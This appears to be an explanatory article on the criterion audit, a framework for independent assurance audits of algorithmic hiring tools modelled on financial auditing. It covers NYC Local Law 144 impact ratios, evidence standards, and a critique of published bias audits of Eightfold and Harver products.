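# The Criterion Audit: Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems Modelled on Financial Auditing

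## What is a criterion audit, and what does it borrow from financial auditing?

A criterion audit is an independent external evaluation that uses public criteria to decide whether an algorithmic system meets a law or standard. The auditor gathers evidence from the auditee (the organisation whose system is being examined), compares it with the criteria and issues an opinion that other people can rely on. Assurance is the justified confidence this opinion gives them. The term "assurance" and the method both come from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and reports on them to investors.

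Khoa Lam, Benjamin Lange, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Jovana Davidovic, Shea Brown and Ali Hasan proposed the criterion audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2024 paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They were responding to a growing number of regulations that called for audits of AI systems when auditors had no agreed practices, procedures, terms or standards for checking compliance. For example, New York City's law on hiring tools sets one statistical analysis as a minimum but does not specify how an auditor should check the data behind it.

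All six authors worked for BABL AI, a for-profit firm that had used the framework for audits under the New York law since 2022. Werner's *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the firm's announcement of the paper, calls the work the basis of its New York method and lists Brown as chief executive, Lam as chief product officer and Davidovic as chief ethics officer. The authors declare their employment in the paper and acknowledge that wide adoption of audits is in their business interest. That interest extends beyond audit fees, because the paper argues that algorithm auditors need training and accreditation, and BABL AI offers a certification for them, as Brown noted in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). This doesn't make the framework wrong, and the authors are frank about its weaknesses. But their claims that the method is efficient and scalable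 rest on argument and their own practice, with no comparison against another method.

### The parts of a financial audit

Financial audits exist because investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves, and the managers who report its profit have reasons to overstate it.

A financial audit begins with a claim, the company's financial statements. *All About Auditors* (2002), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that management prepares these statements and remains responsible for them. The statements must follow a set of rules, which in the United States are the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). The auditor gathers evidence by inspecting records, watching how the company works, questioning staff and seeking confirmations. The auditor then forms an independent opinion on whether the statements comply with the rules in all material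 respects, meaning that any errors are too small to change a reader's decisions. If the auditor cannot conclude that they do, the company must change its statements or go without a standard audit report. The readers of the statements include investors, banks that may lend to the company, and businesses that deal with it.

The auditor's opinion covers less than many readers assume. A company can publish honest accounts even if its business is failing. According to *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's definition of the auditor's task, the opinion gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

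Each part has a counterpart in a criterion audit. For a hiring tool, the correspondence looks like this:

| Part | Financial audit | Criterion audit of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Management's financial statements | The auditee's account of its tool, including its own bias tests |
| Rules for the claim | Accounting standards | Public audit criteria that implement a law or standard |
| Evidence | Books, records, confirmations | Documents, test results, interviews |
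| Opinion | Whether the accounts follow the rules | Whether the tool meets the criteria |
| Readers | Investors and lenders | Employers, job applicants, regulators |

Brown argues that the logic of an audit lies in the relation between claim, evidence and independent opinion, whatever the subject. This answers the usual objection that AI systems, unlike balance sheets, change and behave in complicated ways. The answer seems right about the structure of an audit, but a practical difficulty remains, as Brown grants. A system's outputs can vary from one run to the next and with the people it assesses, so an auditor has to decide how many outputs make an adequate sample.

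The analogy is also weaker for both the organisation being audited and the people who read the report. A listed company has to publish accounts in a standard form, but an AI developer has no equivalent document ready, and the audit may be the first time anyone writes the claim down. A shareholder who dislikes an audit report can sell the shares, while a job applicant who reads an unfavourable bias audit can do much less about it.

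### Reporting standards and auditing standards

A financial audit involves two sets of standards. The company follows reporting standards, which specify, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. The auditor follows auditing standards, which specify how to plan the work, what evidence to seek and what the report must contain. A clean US audit report refers to both. The PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, provides model wording in its standard *AS 3101*. In that wording, the auditor first gives the opinion that the accounts conform with a reporting framework and then states that the audit followed PCAOB standards.

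Different bodies write the reporting standards and the auditing standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the reporting standards for American organisations that follow GAAP, according to UM-Flint's *FASB*, a university library guide. The auditing standards have a similar name, GAAS. Under GAAS, the auditor's report must state whether the accounts follow GAAP, according to the PCAOB's *Generally Accepted Auditing Standards*, a text in force until the end of 2016.

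The international pair works the same way. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) govern the accounts in more than 140 jurisdictions, and the IFRS Foundation credits them to the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) govern the auditor and come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The *International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board Fact Sheet* lists the board's standards for auditing, assurance, related services and quality control, and the list does not include IFRS.

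Lam and colleagues blur the distinction between reporting standards, such as IFRS, and auditing standards, such as GAAS. They expand GAAS as accounting standards, and they credit IFRS to the IAASB rather than the similarly named IASB. The slip is easy to make, but it matters because AI auditing had no settled standards of either kind in 2024. Without reporting standards, nobody can tell a developer how equal the outcomes for men and women must be, or which outcomes to count. Even if two auditors use the same criteria, they may demand very different amounts of proof when there are no auditing standards. Someone who confuses the two kinds of standards may not realize that these problems need separate remedies.

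In a criterion audit, the criteria correspond to GAAP and the audit procedure corresponds to GAAS, although the criteria and procedure overlap. Most of the detailed New York criteria begin with "Evidence shall", so a single sentence often specifies both what the auditee must have done and what the auditor must see.

Auditing standards are easier to borrow than criteria. Lam and colleagues recommend that AI auditors train on existing financial standards for audit evidence, the risk of misstatement and quality control within audit firms. Two years later Brown made a sharper distinction than the paper had, arguing that professional rules for assurance already exist and that criteria for how AI systems behave are missing. Brown cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on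 existing assurance standards, but criteria for the behaviour of the algorithms were largely absent, so audit firms had to devise their own. Brown sells such audits and so has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits the gap that the paper described.

### The four conditions and the test of suitable criteria

Lam and colleagues set four conditions for a criterion audit:

- The criteria are public and standardised, so that outsiders can see what the auditor checked and different auditors can check the same things.
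- There is a normative framework to measure against, such as a law, a regulation or a recognised standard. The auditor does not decide what counts as acceptable bias.
- The auditors have training and accreditation, because many criteria call for judgment. An auditor may have to decide, for instance, whether an auditee chose an appropriate dataset.
- The public sees at least part of the results. The report must show whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, while the underlying documents can stay private.

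The auditor must also be independent of the auditee. The law may require this, or an audit firm may bind itself to rules stricter than the law's. Financial auditing has a long history of legal independence requirements, but AI auditors have had to rely far more on voluntary rules. A firm that adopts such rules loses business if its competitors are less strict.

The idea that criteria must themselves pass a test comes from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance engagements on matters other than historical financial information. Accountants apply it to sustainability reports and to statements of legal compliance, among other things. It requires at least three parties: someone responsible for the subject, a practitioner who examines it, and intended users who rely on the result. It also requires suitable criteria, and it defines suitability by five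 characteristics:

- *Relevance*: the criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- *Completeness*: they omit no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- *Reliability*: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- *Neutrality*: the resulting information is free from bias.
- *Understandability*: the intended users can understand it.

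Vague expectations cannot be audited. In Brown's view, "the system is fair" is not an auditable claim, but a claim that selection rates stay within a stated tolerance of each other, under a named standard, would be. Precision is not enough, because two exact measures of the same thing can disagree. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by the number of complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. A hiring tool raises the same problem, since the auditee might count a candidate as successful on getting an interview or only on getting the job.

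The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process and they are relevant to the users' needs. Other criteria need more scrutiny. On this reading, the presumption covers the bias calculation in BABL AI's New York criteria, which the city's rules require, but not the requirements on governance and risk assessment, which the firm added itself. These additions may well be sensible, and Lam and colleagues justify them by the research literature and their experience as practitioners.

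### How it differs from other kinds of scrutiny

People also use "AI audit" for activities that differ from a criterion audit, including internal audits and consulting. In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its systems and controls. This can go deeper than an outsider's visit and lead to repairs before release, but it gives the public no independent party to rely on. Consulting has a similar limit, even when outsiders do the work, because the client decides the scope and is generally the only one to benefit.

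Journalists and academics can investigate a system from outside, without its owner's permission and with no obligation to the owner. A well-known example is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score for the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend. Outside investigators choose their own questions and can expose harms that no law covers. However, they usually lack access to internal records, and they have no fixed list of requirements against which to declare a system compliant.

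A risk or impact assessment examines what could go wrong, for whom and how badly. It is exploratory and has no natural pass mark. The criterion audit uses such an assessment as evidence. The auditee carries it out, and the auditor checks that it exists and is adequate. Certification of a management system, for example under the international standard ISO 42001, shows that an organisation has procedures for managing AI. But as Brown points out, an organisation with excellent paperwork can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs.

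### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

The paper's worked example is Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in November 2021. Its final rule took effect in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and must have no financial interest in the organisations that do. The audit must at least compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

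The comparison starts from a rate for each group. For a tool that sorts candidates into those who advance and those who do not, this is the selection rate, the share of the group that advances. For a tool that gives scores, it is the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio then divides each group's rate by the rate of the best-placed group:

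impact ratio = rate of the group ÷ highest rate of any group

If a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. If the tool scores candidates instead, the scoring rate is the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. When 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women do so, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. The calculation uses the median by convention, whatever cut-off the employer applies, so an employer who interviews only the top tenth of candidates could produce a much larger gap, or a smaller one, than the scoring rates suggest.

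Readers tend to judge these figures by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines of 1978. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Both examples above have ratios below 0.8. The rule is crude with small numbers. If four of five men and three of five women advance, the ratio is 0.75, but if one more woman advances, it rises to 1.

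Local Law 144 does not set 0.8 or any other ratio as a pass mark, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.6, provided that the audit is recent and its summary is public. BABL AI's criteria also require the auditee to explain any ratio below 0.8. Neither the law nor the firm's criteria require figures for age or disability, so an older applicant could read a complete and accurate summary without learning anything about how the tool treats people their age.

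## How does the auditor gather evidence and reach an opinion?

In a standard criterion audit, the auditee tests its own system and the auditor checks the testing. Lam and colleagues built both their procedure and their New York criteria on this division of labour.

### The five steps

The audit begins with scoping, in which the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works, how people use it and whether anyone has tested it for bias. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes a stage before scoping. The firm asks a prospective auditee whether it has tested its tool enough to qualify for an audit, and offers guidance if it has not. This is practical because an auditor cannot check tests that nobody has run. But the same firm later judges the result, and more detailed guidance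 comes closer to consulting.

Next, the auditee submits documents for each criterion. For a hiring tool, these might include the results of the bias test, a risk assessment and the charter of a committee responsible for bias. The auditor reads them, asks for more documents or interviews where there are gaps, and forms an initial opinion. If several auditors divide the work, they have to tell each other what they find. Lam and colleagues give the example of a tool that lists candidates over several pages, so that recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because a ratio calculated without page position could miss the bias.

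The third step is verification, in which the auditor decides whether the evidence is true. They might examine official communication logs or watch the auditee's staff repeat a calculation during an interview. The auditor then reaches a final opinion on each criterion.

The audit report is then published. Besides the results and the opinion, it can describe the algorithm, the scope of the audit, the auditor's independence and the work done. The auditee may read a draft, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions.

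Finally, the system receives a certificate stating the outcome. A certificate is easy to display without its context, and the IAASB does not let practitioners report by a symbol alone. A written report must be readily available wherever the symbol appears.

The firm's practice has since changed somewhat. Brown (2026), in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, describes four steps: agree on the scope and terms, design procedures that focus on where serious problems are most likely, carry out those procedures, and issue a report. Most audits take five to eight weeks. Certification is no longer a separate step, and Brown calls the firm's current criteria "proprietary". This may mean only that the firm owns them, but a criterion audit needs criteria that the public can read. BABL AI drafts a public report only if the regulator requires one, so publication is also less certain than the 2024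 procedure implies.

### Direct assessment and indirect verification

In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. A bias test requires access to the model, either in full or through an intermediary, and a risk assessment requires access to people the system affects. In indirect verification, the auditee does this work and submits evidence of it, and the auditor evaluates how well the auditee did it. An auditor can also combine the two methods.

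Lam and colleagues based these approaches loosely on two kinds of assurance engagement. In what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the subject against the criteria and reports the result. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures the subject, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. A financial audit has the same form as an attestation engagement, because managers prepare the accounts and the auditor checks them. Indirect verification therefore resembles financial auditing more closely than direct verification does.

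### How the auditor judges evidence

BABL AI says that its auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence. The standard separates sufficiency, the quantity of evidence, from appropriateness, its quality. Appropriate evidence is relevant to the claim and reliable. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, so an auditor who doubts a vendor's figures gains little from seeing the same figures again.

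The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk of material misstatement, which is the risk that the auditee's information was seriously wrong before the audit began. The IAASB divides this risk into inherent risk, which is how prone the information is to error, and control risk, the chance that the auditee's own checks will miss the error. Inherent risk is high if, for example, a vendor guessed candidates' sex from their first names. The auditor cannot directly influence either risk, but can do more thorough work where they are high to lower detection risk, the chance that the audit also misses the error.

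BABL AI's governance criteria provide some evidence about control risk. They require a person or committee to be accountable for bias, have influence over product changes, and have proof that it carried out its duties. But they do not specifically require anyone to check that the figures in the bias test match the underlying records.

The PCAOB also says that evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider than when it comes only from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly. Indirect verification is less reliable by both rules. To compensate, the auditor must test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it, and can never rely on asking staff alone.

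A newer rule covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and then passed to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and find out whether the company changed it, or test the controls over it. According to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from the accountants' association WICPA, the rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The rule does not bind auditors of hiring tools, but it suits their work because some vendors get applicant data from the employers that use their tools.

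### A small error that matters

Suppose a vendor tests its tool on 500 men and 500 women and reports that the tool selected 300 men and 240 women. The selection rates are 60% and 48%, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. But the tool actually selected 230 women, or 46%, so the true ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.77.

The vendor has recorded the wrong result for ten candidates in a thousand. The auditor treats this error as material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. Size is only one consideration, as it is for company accounts under *AS 3105*, the PCAOB's standard on opinions other than a clean one. The IAASB lists others, including whether a result departs from a threshold, whether the error affects compliance with the law and whether someone made it deliberately.

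The miscount matters here because it raises the ratio from 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule, to 0.80, which just satisfies it. BABL AI's criteria require an explanation for ratios below 0.8, so the vendor would not have to give one. An employer choosing between tools might also decide differently if it knew the true ratio. The same miscount would matter much less if it raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95.

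The threshold itself warrants some caution because, with samples of this size, a 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from roughly 0.71 to 0.90, so chance could easily produce a larger shift than the miscount did. BABL AI's criteria help by requiring the auditee to report this uncertainty, but Brown notes that the field has yet to settle how uncertainty relates to material misstatement. The miscount is still worth correcting, because a published interval accounts only for chance and nothing else in the report would alert readers to the error involving the ten women.

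Some audit procedures would find the error and others would not:

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Does it find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the analyst how they counted | Only if the analyst knows and admits it |
| Observation | Watches the analyst repeat the test | Not if the analyst repeats the mistake |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic on the reported totals | No, because 0.48 ÷ 0.60 is 0.80 |
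| Reperformance | Independently repeats the test from the candidate records | Yes, if those records are correct |
| Inspection | Compares the records with, say, the invitations sent to candidates | Yes, if the check includes one of the ten |

The difference between observation and reperformance matters for the third step of a criterion audit. Lam and colleagues suggest "observing the re-performance of a computation in an interview", with the auditee doing the calculation. The PCAOB defines reperformance as the auditor carrying out the procedure independently. Watching someone else do it is observation, which shows what happened at one moment and may change how the person behaves. BABL AI's list of procedures, which is not exhaustive, includes inspection, interviews and observation but not independent reperformance.

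The firm also inspects samples of the test data. A random sample of 25 from the 240 women whom the vendor counted as selected would miss all ten false entries about a third of the time. A sample of 60 would miss them about one time in twenty. The PCAOB says an auditor might examine every item when the procedure is automated, and a computer can easily recount a thousand rows. Sampling makes more sense for tracing rows back to original records, which is slower.

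### What the auditor has to know

Anyone trained in auditing could find the ten women, but judging whether a vendor's method of guessing candidates' sex is good enough, or how its mistakes affect the impact ratio, requires different knowledge. Lam and colleagues therefore ask for both expertise in the subject, such as data science for technical audits or ethics and sociology for social questions, and training in audit procedure and quality control.

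The IAASB similarly requires the person in charge of an engagement to have extensive training and practice in assurance, and to know the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. Specialists can fill gaps in the team's knowledge, but the practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion.

Few auditors of AI systems seem to have both the technical skills and deep training in assurance. In 2024, Lam and colleagues wrote that auditors still learned largely on the job. Brown observed two years later that the firms best able to test AI systems often lack the assurance training, while firms that have it often lack the technical skills. BABL AI has responded by using auditors who have carried out bias and risk assessments for other clients. The UK case study says they hold certificates from ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit schemes for AI. In April 2026, Brown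 instead cited the firm's internal certification programme, which gives outsiders less independent proof of competence.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can offer different degrees of confidence. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that an employer has complied with the law in all material respects. The opinion could still be wrong, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

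For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. The auditor states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the employer has not complied. They might rely mainly on interviews and on whether the figures look plausible, with little testing of controls or outside evidence. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. For this reason, the report must summarise the auditor's procedures and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

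Materiality is the same at both levels of assurance. The ten miscounted women matter equally to readers of either report, but an auditor giving limited assurance is less likely to find them. If that auditor finds signs of the error, they must investigate until they can decide whether it is material.

The level of assurance is a separate choice from who tests the system, so there are four types of engagement:

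| | Attestation: the auditee tests | Direct: the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Thorough checks of the auditee's results, positive opinion | Thorough tests by the auditor, positive opinion |
| Limited assurance | Lighter checks of the auditee's results, negative conclusion | Lighter tests by the auditor, negative conclusion |

Lam and colleagues ask that the report name its level of assurance, such as limited or reasonable, but they don't define their own scale. The law or the parties then set the level. Brown notes that the European Commission required reasonable assurance for audits under the Digital Services Act. BABL AI also says its hiring audits aim to provide reasonable assurance.

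### Pass, fail and the four financial opinions

Financial auditors choose between four opinions. BABL AI has three outcomes for its hiring audits, and they correspond only roughly:

| Financial opinion | Meaning | Closest BABL AI outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Pass |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | Minor remediations |
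| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | Fail |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | None |

The middle outcome, "minor remediations", is the least clear. It means the auditee has something to repair, but a reader cannot tell from the label whether the tool meets the criteria now. The PCAOB, by comparison, requires an auditor who gives a qualified opinion to explain the exception. Under the definition of a criterion audit, a system complies only if it meets every criterion, so a tool that still needs repairs on one of them should not pass. The IAASB leaves more room for judgment. If an organisation complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks a tenth, the practitioner considers how important the tenth is before reaching an overall conclusion.

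The lack of a disclaimer is also awkward. Financial auditors ordinarily use one to decline to give an opinion when a client significantly restricts their work. If a vendor refuses to hand over candidate records, the auditor has not established whether its tool meets the criteria, but a "fail" could suggest that the auditor found a breach.

Lam and colleagues note that AI auditing has no agreed set of outcomes, so readers may not know what to do with a result, and even a plain pass or fail can lose its meaning. Some laws make this worse by requiring no outcome, and under New York's law an employer can comply even if its tool fails the audit. The one exception they found is the European rules for audits of online platforms, which provide for "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative" opinions.

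### Can an auditor rely on the auditee's tests?

Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it saves effort, particularly when an organisation has many algorithms and an internal audit team that already produces test reports. BABL AI adds that the auditor doesn't need to connect to the company's technical systems. The saving is plausible, but neither source gives figures for it.

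The Criterion Audit's second reason is that auditors who run the tests may lack the independence to judge them impartially. Accountants treat self-review as a threat to objectivity, but the IAASB still accepts direct engagements as assurance. An audit firm can also have a reviewer examine the team's main judgments before it issues the report. A job applicant probably has more reason to worry about a vendor that evaluates its own tool, since the vendor wants to sell it.

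The authors concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, in which an auditor approves whatever the auditee submits. In the UK case study, BABL AI also admits that companies can still lie, hide problems or alter test results in ways that its auditors cannot detect.

Financial auditing has this weakness too. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in spotting forged documents. But a financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, and an auditor of a hiring tool needs a comparable outside source. When the auditee is a vendor, the best source may be an employer with its own records of whom it invited to interview. It also helps if the auditee cannot predict which records the auditor will examine. The auditor can keep the details of its checks private even though the criteria must be public.

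Brown, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now calls direct engagements "more thorough" and says they provide stronger evidence. BABL AI sells both kinds, and the article does not compare their results or return to the paper's concern about auditors judging their own tests. Still, the ranking is consistent with the accountants' rule that direct evidence is more reliable. A mixed approach, in which the vendor designs and runs the test and the auditor independently repeats the calculation from the full dataset, could keep much of the saving. That would catch the miscount in the invented example, but not false records. Direct testing has the same weakness if the vendor supplies the data. Employers can reduce this risk by giving their records to the auditor themselves, as Brown describes for audits of vendors' tools under the New York law.

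## What do the published audits of hiring tools show?

BABL AI has audited several commercial hiring tools under Local Law 144, and vendors and employers have put its reports online. Six of these audits, from 2023 to 2026, cover products from Eightfold AI, which sells software that scores how well a candidate fits a job, and Harver, which sells tests of candidates' personality, abilities and job skills. All six audits ended in a pass, and BABL AI says in the reports that it aims to provide reasonable assurance. Readers can repeat some of the arithmetic using figures in the reports, and doing so reveals an error and several choices that affect the results.

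### The 14 criteria

Lam and colleagues derived 14 criteria from the law. Eight concern disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups, intended or not.

| Section | What the auditee must do |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Define the tool |
| | Describe the dataset and justify its use |
| | State which demographic categories the data cover, including at least race/ethnicity and gender |
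| | Define a positive outcome, if the test uses selection rates |
| | Define the selection rate or scoring rate |
| | Identify the group with the highest rate in each category |
| | Disclose the impact ratios of all other groups |
| | Test differences for statistical significance, if the test uses selection rates |
| Governance | Make a person or committee accountable for bias |
| | Define that party's duties |
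| | Prove that the party carried them out |
| Risk assessment | Complete a risk assessment |
| | Identify the risks related to bias |
| | Evaluate those risks appropriately |

*The Criterion Audit* adds governance and risk assessment to the legally required disparate impact analysis because, it argues, an auditor cannot judge that analysis without knowing how the organisation produced it. A vendor chooses the dataset, the outcome to count and the settings to test, and each choice can change the disparate impact ratio.

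Their example of a tool that lists candidates over several pages shows what a risk assessment can add to the ratios. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92. But if the first page shows the top 20 candidates and 14 of them are men, 6% of women and 14% of men reach that page, a ratio of 0.43. If recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, the second ratio matters more to applicants.

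The example resembles a real product. According to Eightfold AI's *Eightfold Matching Model* (2025), the tool's scores can be used to rank candidates in a list, although recruiters can view the candidates in any order. BABL AI's reports on this tool give no results by position in the list. Eightfold may have considered list position in its risk assessment, but the public reports don't list the risks it identified.

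An auditee with a ratio below 0.8 can still pass the audit, but it must justify the ratio. BABL AI's reports define a justification as a reason that "carries normative force, as opposed to solely explanatory power". But by 2025, the criterion required only a justification based on the "potential sources" of the low ratio. A vendor might cite a small sample, which could explain the ratio without showing that the disadvantage is acceptable.

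### Eightfold's Matching Model

Eightfold's Matching Model scores each pairing of a candidate and a job from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reports a bias test that another company, TruEra, ran on 16.2 million applications from people of known gender. The impact ratio was 0.987 for women. Among groups combining gender and race, the lowest ratio was 0.830, for white women, whose scoring rate was 60.1% against 72.4% for Black women.

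One criterion required evidence that the data were "within one year of the start date" of the test. TruEra tested the tool in about March 2023, using data from January 2021 to December 2022. The criterion can be read in two ways:

- All the data must be less than a year old. On this reading, the 2023 dataset fails, because more than half of the period it covers is too early.
- The dataset must extend into the year before the test. On this reading, it passes, because the latest data were about two months old.

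BABL AI passed the dataset without publishing its reasoning. The first reading seems more natural, but the wording is ambiguous, so two careful auditors could reach opposite results from the same evidence. The IAASB's test of reliable criteria is meant to prevent this.

The next report on the same tool, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), covers 21.5 million applications from people of known gender. This time Eightfold ran the test itself. The report gives scoring rates of 0.624 for women and 0.599 for men, and an impact ratio of 0.932 for men. But 0.599 ÷ 0.624 is 0.960, and rounding cannot account for the difference, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

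A copy on the website of the trading firm Jump Trading and a second copy, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results 2025* (2025), both give 0.932 and have the same version number. No corrected version appears to be public, and the cause of the error is unknown. If the scoring rates are right, the printed ratio overstates the gap between men and women. The error is probably not material, as both ratios are well above 0.8. It is still an awkward error for an auditor to miss, because the criteria in the same report require evidence that the calculations are accurate, and the auditor could have found it by dividing one printed number by another.

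The missing data matter more, because another 53.2 million applications, about 71% of the total, had no known gender. People who state their gender may differ from those who do not, and a large sample does not correct for that. Suppose these applications had the same mix of men and women as the rest, and the same scoring rate for women, but men's scoring rate was three-quarters of women's. The ratio for all applications would then be about 0.81. Nothing suggests that such a gap exists, but the audit cannot rule it out.

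The 2025 report is more open about this than the 2023 one, which left out applications of unknown gender or race without saying how many there were. But one of the new figures is impossible as worded. The report counts 60.3 million applications of unknown race, yet only 50.9 million with "at least" an unknown gender or an unknown race, a group that should include all 60.3 million.

### Above the median or at it?

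The city defines the scoring rate as the share of a group that scores *above* the sample's median. According to Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), the latest audit of the Matching Model counted candidates who scored *at or above* the median. In that audit, men had a ratio of 0.962, and the lowest ratio for any group was 0.880. Gender was unknown for about 76% of the records.

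The two definitions can give very different results when a tool has only 11 possible scores, because many candidates tie. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Exactly at the median | 40 | 50 | – |
| At or above the median | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |

The same scores fall well short of the four-fifths rule under the city's definition but show perfect equality under the other. The issue may predate 2026. The 2023 audit reported scoring rates of 51.4% for men and 50.8% for women, although no more than half of a sample can score above its own median. The calculation must have either counted scores equal to the median or used the median of a different pool.

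### Harver's two audits

The audit of Harver's main platform had very little data, the opposite problem from Eightfold's. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for Harver covers 285 applicants from April and May 2025, of whom 95 were men, 187 were women and three had no known gender. The tool recommended all eight Asian men, the group with the highest rate, and six of the eight men of two or more races, whose impact ratio was therefore 0.750. Recommending one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.875.

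A selection rate of 75% among only eight people is consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 93%, so the low ratio is weak evidence of bias, and failing the tool for that alone would have been unreasonable. The criteria require a justification for such a ratio, but the public report doesn't include one, though BABL AI may have seen it in private. The public report also omits the required analysis of uncertainty, which would have helped readers more than anything else.

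Harver's tool recommended candidates who scored at or above the 46th percentile of "the population". If "the population" meant the applicants in the test, the tool would normally have recommended a little over half of them. It recommended about 88% of the applicants whose gender was known, so the percentile probably came from a different population, which the report does not identify.

Such a high selection rate also makes the impact ratio less informative. The ratio for women was 0.918, above 0.8, but the tool rejected 15% of women and 7% of men. Chance could plausibly explain the difference in a sample this small (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07). Employers can also change the threshold, and a stricter one might produce quite different ratios.

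Harver's Soft Skills Platform, which uses games to measure behavioural traits, had far more data. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide for employers that includes BABL AI's July 2025 report, gives results for 283,256 applicants of known gender. The lowest reported ratio is 0.914, for Asian applicants.

That figure depends partly on which groups count. The criteria let an auditee omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample. Because the rule depends on a group's share of the sample rather than its size, the Soft Skills report gives no ratio for 1,273 men of two or more races, while the other Harver report gives one for a group of eight. If the Soft Skills report had included every group, the highest rate would have been 64.5%, for Native American women, and the ratio for the 1,273 men would have been 0.506 ÷ 0.645, or 0.78. Omitting the Native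 American women is defensible, since there were only 138 of them, but readers can't tell from the printed ratios alone that the choice of benchmark moves a result across the 0.8 line.

### What pooled results can hide

The Soft Skills audit combined results from different jobs, each with its own scoring model. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide differences in opposite directions. Suppose that a tool assesses 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs:

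| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Finance job | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a large gap, but the pooled figures show none.

A Stanford study found this pattern in 4 million real applications to 1,700 job postings, all assessed by one vendor's tool. The researchers describe the study in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026). They found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations, but when they examined each position separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool's recommendations breached the four-fifths rule for their group.

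*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, a *Fortune* article (Lichtenberg, 2026), links the study to pymetrics. The study's results show that a good pooled ratio is weak evidence about any particular job. They do not show that BABL AI's figures are wrong, because the researchers were not checking its audit. The same caution about pooling applies to Eightfold's 2023 test, which combined many clients, industries and settings. An employer that publishes a vendor's pooled audit tells applicants little about how the tool treats people who apply to that employer.

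### An audit with synthetic candidates

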